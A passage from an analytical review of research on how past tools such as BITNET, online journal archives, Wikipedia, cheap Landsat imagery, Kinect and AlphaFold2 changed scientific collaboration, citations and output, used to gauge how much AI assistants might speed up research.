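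The growth in joint papers also started too early for computer networks to be its main cause. Jones and colleagues found steady growth from 1975, six years before BITNET began. The share of joint papers usually rose by 0.8 percentage points a year. It jumped by 3.4 points in 1998, when the internet was spreading widely, but growth then returned to its earlier pace. Adams and colleagues found that mean distance grew faster in the 1990s than in the 1980s, and suggest that better telecommunications may have helped. But growth sped up in only six of their 12 fields. In computer science, mean distance rose only from 138 miles in 1981 to 145 in 1999.

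These studies also locate authors by the university printed on the paper, which can be misleading because researchers often move before their work appears. Hamermesh and Oster (1998), in *Tools or Toys?*, avoided this problem by asking the authors. They studied co-authored articles in three leading economics journals and counted co-authors as distant only if they had lived within 50 miles of each other for less than nine months of the four years before publication. By this definition, distant co-authorship rose from about 5 per cent in the 1970s to about 20 per cent in 1992–96.

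Judging by printed affiliations alone, about 44 per cent of co-authorships in the 1970s would have seemed distant, but most of these co-authors had been near each other while they did at least some of the work. Agrawal and Goldfarb's data have the same weakness. In a sample of 163 collaborations from their study, a substantial fraction were between researchers who had once been at the same institution, most often as professor and student. BITNET may have done more to keep such relationships going than to introduce strangers.

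### Whether distant collaboration improved research

Hamermesh and Oster found that articles by distant co-authors received fewer citations than articles by co-authors who worked near each other, even after controlling for the authors' earlier citations, article length and journal. The gap did not shrink as communication became cheaper. They had expected distant collaborations to produce better papers, since researchers would accept the extra trouble only for an especially good partner.

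Their explanation is that researchers enjoy working with old friends and will accept slightly less successful papers in return. Many authors volunteered that they had gone to graduate school with their co-author or had started the project when they worked at the same place. If so, easier communication can make researchers happier without making their work better. The study can't show whether total output rose, because some of these papers might not have been written without e-mail.

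Jones and colleagues found that in science and engineering, papers by researchers at two universities were 2.9 percentage points more likely to receive above-average citations than papers by collaborators at one university, which had a 32.7 per cent chance. In the social sciences, the difference was 5.8 points. Jones and colleagues adjusted for field, team size and year, but not for how often the researchers' earlier work had been cited, so the difference may partly reflect better researchers working across universities more often.

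How researchers measure distance also matters here. When Hamermesh and Oster used printed affiliations instead of the authors' answers, the disadvantage of distance became a very weak advantage in the 1990s. Their main result is therefore better evidence of how distance affects a paper, though it covers only economics.

Both studies consider only finished papers, so they miss failed projects, which leave no record. *Team Networks with Partially Observed Links* (Xu, 2025) finds that ignoring such projects leads economists to underestimate how much collaboration adds to research quality. But this finding concerns teamwork in general and does not show that distant teams do better than local ones.

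The COVID-19 pandemic quickly made remote work common. In *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025) studied 1.6 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before journal review. The share of collaborations that were between institutions had been falling since 2015 but rose after 2021. The average distance between co-authors also increased sharply, while first-year citations per preprint declined after 2020.

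Venturini and colleagues suggest that research suffered because scientists had fewer chance meetings. This fits the idea that messages and meetings complement each other, but the evidence is weak. The pandemic reached everyone at once, so no comparison group kept working in person, and it disrupted research in many other ways. A general fall in citations also doesn't show that distant teams were the cause.

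### Elite universities

If researchers can get help from colleagues anywhere, working at a leading university should matter less. Kim, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Are elite universities losing their competitive edge?*, tested this by following researchers in economics and finance who had worked at a top-25 university at some point between 1970 and 2001. Because many of these researchers changed universities, the study could separate the effect of the university from the ability of the researcher. It measured output in journal pages, weighted by the journal's influence and divided among each paper's authors.

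In the 1970s, an economist who moved to a top-five university from outside the top five could expect to publish 60 per cent more. By the 1990s this benefit had almost disappeared. The number of top-25 economics departments that significantly raised their members' output fell from 17 to 2. Having productive colleagues in the same department also stopped making a measurable difference to an economist's output.

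Kim and colleagues attribute the change to better communication. They considered several other explanations, including that researchers who moved were unusual, and found that none fit the data. But their analysis does not compare departments that got a network earlier with those that got it later. They acknowledge that cheaper flights and telephone calls could have contributed. The benefit had also already weakened in the 1980s, before the internet was in general use.

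Jones and colleagues, by contrast, found that elite universities were becoming more central to science. The top 5 per cent of the universities they studied took part in 59.7 per cent of two-university papers in science and engineering in 2001–05. Elite universities worked with one another 14 per cent more often than if partners had been matched at random, and 19 per cent less often with universities in the bottom 80 per cent. Both tendencies had grown stronger over time.

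Kim and colleagues measured how much a university adds to a given researcher's output, whereas Jones and colleagues measured which universities work together. If the best researchers gather at elite universities and choose equally good partners, those universities will work mainly with one another even if they make nobody more productive. Kim and colleagues' data support this account, because the gap in average output between the top 25 universities and the rest widened over the three decades even as the benefit of working at a top university disappeared.

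The same could happen with AI. Even if an AI assistant helped a given researcher equally at any laboratory, the gap between laboratories could grow if the best researchers moved to the same few places.

One result is harder to reconcile with growing stratification. Kim and colleagues found that, among co-authored papers by scholars at top-25 universities, the share with a co-author at a non-elite university rose from 32 per cent in the early 1970s to 61 per cent by 2004. This is partly because their "non-elite" group begins at rank 26, whereas Jones and colleagues' top tier contains about 33 universities and their second tier continues to about rank 66. A partnership that Kim and colleagues count as elite with non-elite can therefore be between two universities in Jones and colleagues' top two tiers.

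Partnerships between strong and weak universities can also grow in number while their share of all partnerships falls. Suppose 20 of 100 joint papers are written by researchers at an elite university with researchers at one near the bottom. Later there are 400 joint papers, and 60 are of this kind. Researchers at the weaker universities now write three times as many papers with elite partners, but these papers have fallen from 20 to 15 per cent of all joint papers.

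This also helps to explain how BITNET could have brought together engineers at top-tier and middle-tier universities during a period of growing stratification. Agrawal and Goldfarb estimated BITNET's effect on pairs of universities that were connected to it, while Jones and colleagues measured the combined result of everything that changed over 30 years, including changes that favoured elite universities. Even in the BITNET data, the lowest third of universities had no measurable increase in papers or in partnerships with the top tier.

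## Online access to papers and data

BITNET and NSFNET made it easier for scientists to reach one another. From the mid-1990s, journals and data archives also went online, so scientists could find and read existing work without going to a library or paying for a copy. AI assistants do a similar job when they search the literature, so the effects of online access are a rough guide to the value of that part of their work.

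### Online journals and citations

Early studies found that online articles received far more citations than printed ones. Lawrence (2001), for example, compared computer science papers from the same conferences and found that those available online had 336 per cent more citations than those available only in print. In *Does Online Availability Increase Citations?* (2015), McCabe and Snyder suspected that better papers had been more likely to go online.

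They collected data on 100 economics and business journals. They found out when the full text of each annual volume first went online and counted the citations the volume received each year from 1980 to 2005. The first volumes went online in 1995, and 88 per cent of all volumes were online by 2005.

Comparing online journals with print journals can overstate the effect of online access, because the journals that go online may already be cited more. Suppose a leading journal's articles receive 80 citations in the year before they go online and 84 in the year after, while a lesser journal stays print-only and receives 20 citations in both years. Comparing the two journals in the second year suggests that online access raises citations by 320 per cent, while comparing each journal with its own past suggests an increase of 5 per cent.

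Even comparing a journal's citations before and after it went online can mislead, because citations change as articles age. In McCabe and Snyder's data, the average volume's citations rose for five years after publication, to about three times their first-year level, and then slowly declined. If a volume goes online two years after publication, its citations will usually keep rising for another three years even if nobody reads it online.

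McCabe and Snyder estimated the effect several times, adding controls for these problems one by one. Each row of the table gives the median of ten estimates, which cover articles from five decades and citations from two periods.

| What the analysis controls for | Median effect of online access on citations |
|---|---|
| Year of publication and year of citation | +297% |
| The same, plus differences between journals | +5% |
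| The same, plus differences between volumes of a journal | +4% |
| The same, plus the usual rise and fall of citations with age | +0.4% |

(McCabe and Snyder's text puts the last two medians at 5 and 1 per cent, slightly above what their ten estimates imply.)

The naive estimate is about 60 times the one that controls for differences between journals. Most of the apparent effect arose because leading journals went online before others.

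Controlling for age changes the median much less, but it greatly changes the estimates for some articles. For articles published in 1986–95 and cited in 2000–05, the estimate without the control was a gain of 11 per cent, with a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is strong evidence of an effect by the usual standards. With the control, the estimate was a loss of 1 per cent, with a standard error of 2 points.

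McCabe and Snyder could separate the effect of online access on citations from the effect of age because archives often put many volumes online at once. In 1996, the digital journal archive JSTOR released more than 30 years of the *American Economic Review* together. The 1956 volume went online at age 40 and the 1957 volume at age 39, so the 1956 volume shows how often a volume is cited at age 39 without online access.

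Early claims about any new tool can be wrong for the same two reasons. Researchers who adopt an AI assistant first may already publish more than their colleagues, just as leading journals went online first. They may also adopt it at a stage of their careers when their output is rising anyway. If the first published estimates of a tool's effect come from simply comparing users with non-users, a forecaster should expect better studies to find much smaller effects, and perhaps none.

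Studies of free access, as opposed to online access, found the same pattern. McCabe and Snyder describe a study by Gaule and Maystre (2011) of authors who paid $1,000 to make their articles in a leading science journal free to read six months early. When Gaule and Maystre accounted for the possibility that authors chose to pay for their better articles to be free, the estimated effect on citations fell by 80 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

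In a randomised trial, Davis and colleagues (2008) made some physiology articles free immediately and kept the rest behind a subscription for a year. After that year, the free articles had not been cited more often than the others, although the Wilson Quarterly's *Virtually Invisible* reports that they were read much more often. Many of the extra readers may not have been researchers, and researchers who needed an article may already have had a subscription.

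### Where online access did help

The average effect of online access on citations was near zero, but JSTOR was a clear exception. McCabe and Snyder found that doubling the number of institutions that subscribed to JSTOR raised citations to its articles by about 10 per cent. Where JSTOR was the only online source, the gain was 17 per cent for articles from 1956–65 and 4 per cent for those from 1986–95. The standard errors are 7 and 3 percentage points, so the gain for the newer articles could be zero. Old Elsevier articles, which were available through the publisher's own website, showed no measurable gain.

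This difference makes sense. Libraries often kept old volumes in remote storage, and the main index of economics articles covered nothing published before 1969. JSTOR offered complete runs of many important journals and opened its archive about five years before Elsevier did. Newer articles were easier to get without JSTOR. Of the economics articles published in 2005, 53 per cent were available as free drafts on authors' web pages or in public collections, compared with 16 per cent of those from 1995.

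McCabe and Snyder's regressions partly compare volumes that had just come online with volumes that were already online. If researchers took several years to learn to use online archives, the effect on the earlier volumes was still growing, so the estimates may be slightly too low.

A 10 per cent gain in citations also does not mean a 10 per cent gain in research. In a simple model McCabe and Snyder use to relate the two, a researcher obtains an article if its value exceeds the trouble of getting it. Suppose 100 articles have values spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the trouble of getting one falls from 5 to 4. The researcher now obtains 60 articles instead of 50, or 20 per cent more. The total value of those articles, minus the trouble of getting them, rises by 44 per cent, from 125 to 180, because the 50 articles the researcher would have obtained anyway are now easier to get too.

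McCabe and Snyder prove that, for most common distributions of value, the percentage gain to readers is at least as large as the percentage rise in citations. They assume that the value of one article does not depend on how many others the researcher has read. If the tenth article on a subject adds less than the first, the result may not hold. The gain also covers only what researchers get from reading, so the researcher uplift would be smaller.

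### Whether searching online narrowed science

Easier searching might also change which ideas researchers build on. *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (Evans, 2008) used a database of 34 million articles and found that as more journal issues went online, researchers cited newer articles, cited fewer different articles and journals, and concentrated their citations on fewer of them. Evans suggested that online search and hyperlinks lead researchers quickly to the prevailing opinion, whereas people browsing in print come across other work by accident. Searching online could help a field reach agreement sooner, but it could also lead researchers to neglect good ideas.

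McCabe and Snyder dispute Evans's method, which assumed a single trend in citations over time for all journals and did not allow for how citations to each volume rise and fall with age. His data on online availability also left out JSTOR and the first years of online access. To see how much such choices matter, McCabe and Snyder applied the method of a later paper by Evans and Reimer (2009) to their own journals. Online access seemed to raise citations to the newest articles by 33 per cent, close to the 26 per cent Evans and Reimer reported for economics and business. When McCabe and Snyder added controls for age and time, the effect fell to 1 per cent, with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

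Without those controls, online access also seemed to reduce citations to articles from 1966–85 by 12 to 19 per cent. A method that produces false gains for new articles and false losses for old ones will make online access appear to shift attention from old work to new. This could explain part of Evans's 2008 result.

McCabe and Snyder's results suggest that online access broadened citation. Doubling JSTOR subscriptions raised the share of articles from 1956–65 that received at least one citation in a given year by about 18 per cent, with a standard error of 7 points, though the effect disappeared for the most recent articles. JSTOR also increased citations to both popular and obscure articles. These results cast doubt on Evans's explanation, but they cover only economics and business, so citations in other fields may still have narrowed.

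Citations may also be a poor guide to what researchers read. Open Access News (2008), a blog about free access to research, pointed out that researchers could be looking at more articles while citing fewer. Their wider reading might help them choose better references.

Evans has since found a different kind of broadening. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, measured how often researchers cite a paper without citing any of the work it drew on or any that followed it. This usually means they are borrowing a self-contained method or result, often from another field. The average share of such citations rose from 22 per cent in 1991 to 38 per cent in 2024.

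Fang and Evans suggest that the internet may have helped broaden research, but their evidence is a trend without a comparison group. It also differs from Goldstein's finding that scientists cited more work from their own field after NSFNET. A forecaster has no good reason to assume that easier searching will narrow or broaden research.

### An experiment with Wikipedia

In *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) randomized what went online, whereas journals and archives chose what to post. They paid PhD students to write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover. In January 2015 they uploaded a random half and withheld the other half. The uploaded articles, or the pages that editors merged them into, received an average of more than 4,400 views a month.

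Scientists rarely cite Wikipedia even when they use it, so Thompson and Hanley looked for its influence in the wording of papers in 50 leading chemistry journals. They scored the similarity between each paper and each Wikipedia article from 0 to 100 per cent, giving more weight to rare words. They then compared papers published in the six months before the upload with papers published three to nine months after it.

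The average similarity was about 1.5 per cent. In the revised version of the study, Thompson and Hanley found that uploading an article raised similarity by 0.033 percentage points (standard error 0.010) relative to the articles they kept back, which is about 2 per cent of the average. They calculate that each Wikipedia article influenced roughly 250 chemistry papers to some extent, assuming that the effect was confined to the papers most similar to it and that other publishers' journals responded like Elsevier's.

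The effect was largest in papers' introductions and smallest in their methods sections. Wikipedia may therefore have influenced how chemists described their work more than what they did in the laboratory. But most chemists whose papers appeared within nine months of the upload would have planned their experiments before it, so the study could hardly have detected a change in methods.

Thompson and Hanley also looked at 107 papers listed in the Wikipedia articles. Papers listed in the uploaded articles received 91 per cent more citations than those listed in the articles they kept back. This figure comes from a model of citation counts, which a few heavily cited papers can strongly influence. When they used the logarithm of citations, which reduces that influence, the gain was about 24 per cent and not statistically significant. Neither model, as reported, adjusts for the papers' citations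 before the experiment. Wikipedia probably does send some scientists to the papers it lists, but 91 per cent is a poor estimate of the size of this effect.

A second wave of the experiment used 45 articles on econometrics, but they attracted less than a thirtieth as many views per article as the chemistry ones, too few for a useful test. The chemistry results therefore show the effect of a new source when researchers take an interest in it, and they don't always do so.

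### Cheaper satellite images

Data can be harder to obtain than papers. Landsat, a NASA programme, has photographed the Earth from space since 1972, and researchers use the images to study things like deforestation and the growth of cities. In 1985 the US government transferred the programme to a private company, which charged $4,400 per image and did not let buyers share them. The government took the programme back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and allowed free sharing. A typical study needed at least six images, so its data would have cost at least $26,400 before 1995. Afterwards they would have cost at least $15,000, or nothing if a colleague already had the images.

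Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, studied about 24,000 publications that used or mentioned Landsat. The price of Landsat images fell everywhere at once, but the supply varied by location because of clouds and technical faults. They divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across and compared blocks that had many good images in 1985 with blocks that had few. If cheaper images lead to more research, the fall in price should have produced more new research on the blocks with many images.

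The number of papers about a well-covered block tripled relative to the others, and the number of highly cited papers rose sixfold. The main text gives no standard errors for either figure, and the second is especially uncertain because highly cited papers were rare, averaging about one per block every 500 years. The chance that a block had any paper in a given year rose by only about 50 per cent, which suggests that much of the increase came from more papers about places researchers were already studying.

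The threefold increase in research that uses Landsat overstates how much research was added, because some of these researchers would otherwise have studied something else or used other data. Nagaraj and colleagues also found that the number of Landsat papers grew faster than the number of other papers in Earth and environmental science, so a general boom in the subject is an unlikely explanation. But researchers switching to Landsat would produce the same pattern. The study is therefore good evidence of how strongly researchers respond when a costly input becomes cheaper, but much weaker evidence of how much additional research results.

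The newcomers studied different places and subjects. After 1995, papers by authors new to Landsat covered 3,982 locations that no earlier Landsat paper had covered, against 1,965 for papers with at least one established user. Most of this gap arose because newcomers wrote more papers, but each of their papers was also 15 per cent more likely to cover a new location. Outside the United States, researchers who were first to study a location worked an average of 3,196 km away from it. Nagaraj and colleagues estimate that established users would have been 5,799 km away. Newcomers also studied new subjects, such as a freshwater snail that spreads disease in China.

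In 2008 the US government made Landsat satellite images free online. According to *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*, downloads increased substantially. Downloads are an even worse measure of research output than paper counts, since researchers have little reason not to download a free image.

### Who gained from better access

Cheaper access should help outsiders most when cost had kept them out, which seems to have been true of Landsat. After 1995, publications grew faster at universities ranked 50 to 200 in the world than at the top 50, and faster in poorer countries than in rich ones. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of blocks, because research in China and several other countries was growing quickly for other reasons.

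JSTOR's effect on citations varied by country. McCabe and Snyder estimate that doubling subscriptions raised citations by American authors by about 10 per cent on average, and by about 27 per cent among authors outside the Western countries, whose libraries probably had fewer printed journals. American authors at universities outside the top 100 gained no more than those at top-100 universities. Libraries at the lower-ranked universities may already have had most of what their authors needed. In Western countries where English is not an official language, JSTOR had no clear effect, perhaps because economists there relied more on national journals that it did not carry.

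A group with few citations can fall further behind in absolute terms even if its percentage gain is larger. In these data, American authors received 59 of every 100 citations and authors outside the West received 6. A 10 per cent gain would give the Americans about six more citations, while a 27 per cent gain would give authors outside the West fewer than two.

Through Research4Life, publishers and United Nations agencies give institutions in poorer countries free or cheap access to journals. Its HINARI programme covers health research, and OARE covers environmental science. *Does online access promote research in developing countries?* (Mueller-Langer, Scheufen and Waelbroeck, 2020) studies OARE in five countries. Joining OARE gives an institution's environmental scientists the journals they need but helps its other scientists much less, so the paper compares fields within the same institution.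 This helps to separate the effect of access from any expansion that led the institution to join.

An earlier version of the study, which covered 18,955 articles from 798 institutions, found that free access increased scientific output. But institutions that already published a lot gained more, and the least productive institutions barely gained. Institutions that lack laboratories, research funding or time away from teaching have bottlenecks that free journals do not remove. Ding and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why some of the lowest-ranked American institutions gained little from BITNET. HINARI probably faces the same limits, though health research may differ from environmental science.

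Thompson and Hanley's results on inequality changed between versions of their paper. In 2017 they reported that Wikipedia helped scientists in poorer countries most, apart from the very poorest, and *New study shows the surprising power of Wikipedia in science* (2017) repeated the claim to a wider audience. In the revised version, which used more journals and measured similarity on a different scale, the effect was largest in the richest fifth of countries and absent in the poorest two-fifths. Thompson and Hanley think the most likely reason is that people in poorer countries use Wikipedia less. They also suggest that a Wikipedia article is more useful to a chemist who can open the journal papers it cites.

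## Tools that take over part of the research: Kinect and AlphaFold

Networks and online archives helped researchers communicate and find existing work, but they still did every step of their projects themselves. An AI assistant also does some of the steps, such as writing code. Its closest precedents are therefore tools that took over a task from specialists. Economists have studied two such tools in detail: Kinect, a motion sensor for a games console, and AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

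### Kinect and motion sensing

A robot that works among people has to detect where they are and how they are moving. Before 2010, some researchers wrote complex software to infer depth from ordinary camera images. Others paid $10,000 to $20,000 for a 3D camera and wrote software to correct its poor images. Kinect, which Microsoft launched on 4 November 2010, cost $150 and did much of this work automatically.

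Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, used Kinect's arrival as a natural experiment. Microsoft designed Kinect for its Xbox console and at first opposed any other use. But an electronics company offered a prize for software to connect Kinect to other devices, and a Spanish student won it on the day Kinect went on sale in Europe. Researchers suddenly had a cheap sensor they had not planned for.

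Furman and Teodoridis studied papers in computer science and electrical engineering from 2007 to 2014. They followed specialists, who had published on motion sensing before Kinect, and newcomers, who first published on it afterwards. They matched both groups with other researchers who had similar earlier output, numbers of co-authors and ranges of topics. The table shows the average number of papers per researcher per year.

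| | 2007–10 | 2011–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| Researchers matched with specialists | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| Newcomers | 1.07 | 1.68 |
| Researchers matched with newcomers | 1.09 | 1.02 |

In the full analysis, specialists' output rose by 9 per cent relative to their matches, or about one extra paper per researcher every ten years. Newcomers' output rose by 65 per cent.

The estimate for newcomers is probably much too high, because Furman and Teodoridis identified them by what they published after Kinect arrived. If every paper in these fields had a 1 per cent chance of being about motion sensing, a researcher who wrote 20 papers in four years would have an 18 per cent chance of counting as a newcomer, while one who wrote five would have a 5 per cent chance. So newcomers would have published more than other researchers even if Kinect had helped nobody.

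The same selection effect could explain why newcomers also published 36 per cent more papers on subjects other than motion sensing, an increase that Furman and Teodoridis interpret as a wider benefit of the tool. Newcomers gained 59 per cent more new co-authors a year, and each paper counts in full for every co-author, so some of their extra output may come from sharing papers with more people. The 9 per cent gain for specialists is more reliable because they had joined the field before Kinect existed.

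Kinect automated much of what the specialists knew how to do, but it did not make them redundant. They covered about 5 per cent more topics a year, and those who had worked most exclusively on motion sensing broadened the most. One specialist began adapting image-recognition software to diagnose malaria and identify tumours. Newcomers covered 43 per cent more topics, but researchers had to take up a new topic to count as newcomers.

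Kinect also changed who worked together. *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (Teodoridis, 2018) found that teams had less need for a motion-sensing specialist once the technology was cheap. Instead, specialists from other fields joined by working with generalists, whose knowledge spans several fields. *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge* (Nagle and Teodoridis, 2020) compared researchers of similar ability who had published on narrower or wider ranges of subjects. A later article, *Don’t underestimate the role of generalists in innovation* (Teodoridis, 2021), reported that those with the wider ranges were three times as likely to use Kinect.

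Kinect automated work and was far cheaper than earlier equipment, and Furman and Teodoridis could not fully separate the effect of automation from the effect of the lower price. This matters little for a forecast about AI assistants, which also do skilled work at a low price. It matters more that Kinect, unlike AI assistants, helped with a narrow set of tasks.

### What AlphaFold2 released

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, its structure. The structure determines what the protein does in a cell and where a drug can attach to it. For example, HIV needs a certain enzyme to reproduce, and researchers used that enzyme's structure to design drugs that fit into it and block it.

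Biologists can cheaply read a protein's amino acid sequence from DNA, but until recently they usually needed an experiment to find its structure. In the most common method, they grow the protein into a crystal, fire X-rays at it and work out the shape from the pattern the X-rays make. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that one structure could take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, scientists have solved about 130,000 different structures, while databases list the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins.

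Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. In a blind test in 2020, its predictions scored nearly 90 out of 100 on average, about the level the organisers considered as accurate as an experiment. Until 2016, winning teams had rarely scored above 40. In July 2021 DeepMind released the program for free, along with 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later it released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, also for free.

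NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026) describes AlphaFold's first release as one of the most clearly defined AI shocks to any scientific field. In one day, biologists received predicted structures for nearly three times as many proteins as experimenters had solved in about 50 years.

### Why the experiments continued

AlphaFold2 does not seem to have led structural biologists, who specialise in solving structures, to do fewer experiments. Hill and Stein counted new structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where scientists deposit them, and found that the rate hardly changed between 2017 and early 2024. Near the end of that period, more than 60 per cent of new structures came from experimental data collected after AlphaFold2's release, so scientists were not just finishing old projects.

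Leading journals kept publishing experimental structures at the same rate, which suggests that other scientists still valued them, though structural biologists may also prefer to continue the work they know best. Predictions can be wrong or incomplete. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted structures with experimental ones, which found that roughly 10 per cent of the amino acids AlphaFold2 had placed "very confidently" were in the wrong position. AlphaFold2 also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a biologist may need its shape with a drug attached.

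AlphaFold2 did make some experiments easier. To interpret an X-ray pattern, scientists often start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it to fit the data. This method, called molecular replacement, is faster than the alternatives but needs a suitable template. Before AlphaFold2, scientists used it for just under half of the X-ray structures with no similar protein in the archive. Afterwards that share rose by 21 percentage points, because scientists could use an AlphaFold2 prediction as the template.

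By early 2024, predictions supplied more than half of the templates that scientists reported for proteins without a close relative in the archive. But about 87 per cent of the structures in Hill and Stein's data were of proteins that already had a relative close enough to serve as a template, so AlphaFold2 could save less work on them.

### How quickly its use spread

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, measured the use of AlphaFold2 by checking which papers cited it. Of the structures that scientists deposited in 2024, 20.5 per cent had an accompanying paper that cited AlphaFold2. Use followed an S-curve, growing rapidly and then levelling off, as universities' adoption of BITNET had. Sun and colleagues found that data up to late 2022, 18 months after AlphaFold2's release, would have been enough to predict the levelling off.

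This is a reason not to extrapolate a tool's early growth. But citations can level off while use continues to rise, because scientists often stop citing a tool once it becomes routine. An AI assistant may also attract new users each time it improves substantially, whereas AlphaFold2's predictions changed little after release.

Researchers whose work built on AlphaFold2 appear to have submitted 45 to 49 per cent more structures than comparable structural biologists, according to *AI in Science*, a report for the Innovation Growth Lab (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025). But they published only 2.5 per cent more papers, and their laboratories published 5.1 per cent more.

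The gain in structures is compatible with Hill and Stein's nearly constant total. If scientists who cited AlphaFold2 produced 20.5 of every 100 structures in 2024, and the tool had raised their output by 47 per cent, they would have produced about 14 without it. The total would then have been about 93 instead of 100, so AlphaFold2 would have raised it by about 7 per cent. Such a rise would be easy to miss in a count with no comparison group.

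Even 7 per cent may overstate AlphaFold2's effect. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched users with similar researchers, but those who take up a new tool may be about to produce more anyway. They also examined researchers who built on other important new methods in structural biology, and found that their publications rose by a similar amount. The small gain in papers may therefore partly reflect the kind of researcher who adopts new methods. AlphaFold2 users' gain in structures was larger than that of researchers who built on the other methods, which is better evidence that AlphaFold2 itself helped.

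AlphaFold2 was free to use, but researchers did not benefit from it equally. According to Hill and Stein, Yu (2026) found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it, which widened the citation gap between them and less-cited colleagues. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson report that an earlier version of Yu's study found that adopters received 8 per cent more citations but did not publish more papers. In structural biology, a prediction is most useful to someone who can also run the experiment. Kinect, by contrast, let people without specialist training skip much of the difficult work, which may be why it attracted so many outsiders.

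### Research on newly predicted proteins

Most scientists who use protein structures study what proteins do, how they interact and how they contribute to disease, rather than solving the structures themselves. To find out whether AlphaFold2 affected their research, Hill and Stein used the fact that it provided much more new information about some proteins than others.

The treated group consists of proteins with no experimental structure before July 2021, for which AlphaFold2's prediction was often the first detailed picture. The control group consists of proteins that already had an experimental structure, so the prediction added little. If AlphaFold2 helped research, the number of papers about the treated group should have grown relative to the number about the control group.

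Hill and Stein took 546,646 proteins from a database in which trained biologists link each protein to the important papers about it. About 92 per cent had unsolved structures. They counted papers from 2017 to 2024 and excluded those that reported structures, so that they could measure AlphaFold's effect on other kinds of research.

Scientists had studied the solved proteins much more than the unsolved ones. In 2017–20, the average solved protein had 2.5 papers and the average unsolved protein had 0.17, with each paper about several proteins divided equally among them. Because of this gap, Hill and Stein assumed that without AlphaFold2 the number of papers would have changed by the same percentage in both groups, rather than by the same number. The trends before the release were consistent with this assumption.

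Research on unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to research on solved ones, depending on how one counts papers about several proteins. By 2024 the relative gain was 35 to 40 per cent. For example, AlphaFold2 revealed the structure of a protein that nobody had connected with reproduction. This led the team of Andrea Pauli, a biologist who studies fertilisation in zebrafish, to propose that the protein helps sperm recognise eggs, and then to test the idea with experiments.

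The estimates can also show how each group changed separately. The table compares papers per year from 2022 onwards with earlier years.

| How the study counts papers | Solved proteins | Unsolved proteins | Relative gain for unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full for every protein | −39% | −29% | +16% |
| Divided among the proteins | −39% | −26% | +22% |
| Papers about one protein only | −38% | −23% | +25% |

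The number of papers fell in both groups, but it fell less for unsolved proteins, which produced the relative gain. Much of the fall may have occurred because the database's staff take time to add recent papers. If they add papers about little-known proteins sooner, the measured gain for 2024 could be too high. The data do not show that biologists published more papers in total.

### Faster research or different research

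A relative gain can come from additional research or from scientists moving from one subject to another. Before AlphaFold2, about 44 per cent of the papers in Hill and Stein's data, divided among proteins, concerned unsolved proteins. Suppose biologists publish 100 papers a year, 56 on solved proteins and 44 on unsolved ones. The estimated gain of 22 per cent could then arise in either of these ways:

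| | Solved proteins | Unsolved proteins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 56 | 44 | 100 |
| After, if the new papers are additional | 56 | 54 | 110 |
| After, if scientists only change subject | 51 | 49 | 100 |

In both cases, papers on unsolved proteins rise by about 22 per cent relative to the others, but the field publishes 10 per cent more papers in one case and no more in the other. The field's total output could rise by more than 10 per cent if AlphaFold2 also increased research on solved proteins. Some biologists probably changed subject, because they did not suddenly have more time, laboratory space or funding. The Landsat study had a similar problem, since researchers who started using satellite images might otherwise have studied something else.

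Science still benefits if the five papers that scientists move to unsolved proteins are more useful than the ones they replace, even though the number of papers stays the same. But a forecaster who treated the 22 per cent as research uplift would be mistaking a change in what scientists study for an increase in how fast they work.

Hill and Stein also found that by 2024, papers on unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50 per cent more often than papers on solved proteins, which supports the idea that AlphaFold2 caused the shift. However, only about 2 per cent of all the papers cited it. If AlphaFold2 was responsible for a gain of 35 to 40 per cent in 2024, most of the papers it made possible must not have cited it. Hill and Stein think scientists probably cite it less often than they should, but the gap between the citation rate and the estimated gain is large.

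AlphaFold2's database omitted proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids, so Hill and Stein also compared unsolved proteins just above that limit with those below it. Research on the proteins with predictions grew far more, but the estimates for 2024 range from a doubling to a 200-fold increase. The comparison therefore supports a positive effect but doesn't give a useful estimate of its size.

### Whether AlphaFold2 widened research

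Sun and colleagues found a similar shift in different data. They used a language model to identify papers that probably relied on protein structures, and compared them with other papers about genes. By 2025, the share of structure-using papers that studied genes without an experimental structure was about 5 percentage points higher than it would have been without AlphaFold2. This strengthens the evidence for a shift towards unsolved proteins, but a change in shares again does not show whether total research increased.

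They also looked at which proteins experimenters chose. They counted a structure as novel if nobody had already solved one for a protein sharing roughly 70 per cent or more of its sequence. Before AlphaFold2, the share of novel structures was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the earlier trend.

The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold2 and in proteins for which its predictions had the highest confidence. But scientists who already planned to study unusual proteins had the most reason to use the tool, so comparing papers that cite it with those that don't may overstate its influence. The overall change has no comparison group, and a declining share has to level off eventually, even without AlphaFold2.

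Sun and colleagues explain their result with a simple model in which a researcher chooses the project with the highest expected value after costs. Suppose two projects cost the same. Studying a familiar protein has a 60 per cent chance of success and success is worth 100, while studying an unfamiliar one has a 20 per cent chance and success is worth 200. The expected values before costs are 60 and 40, so the researcher chooses the familiar protein.

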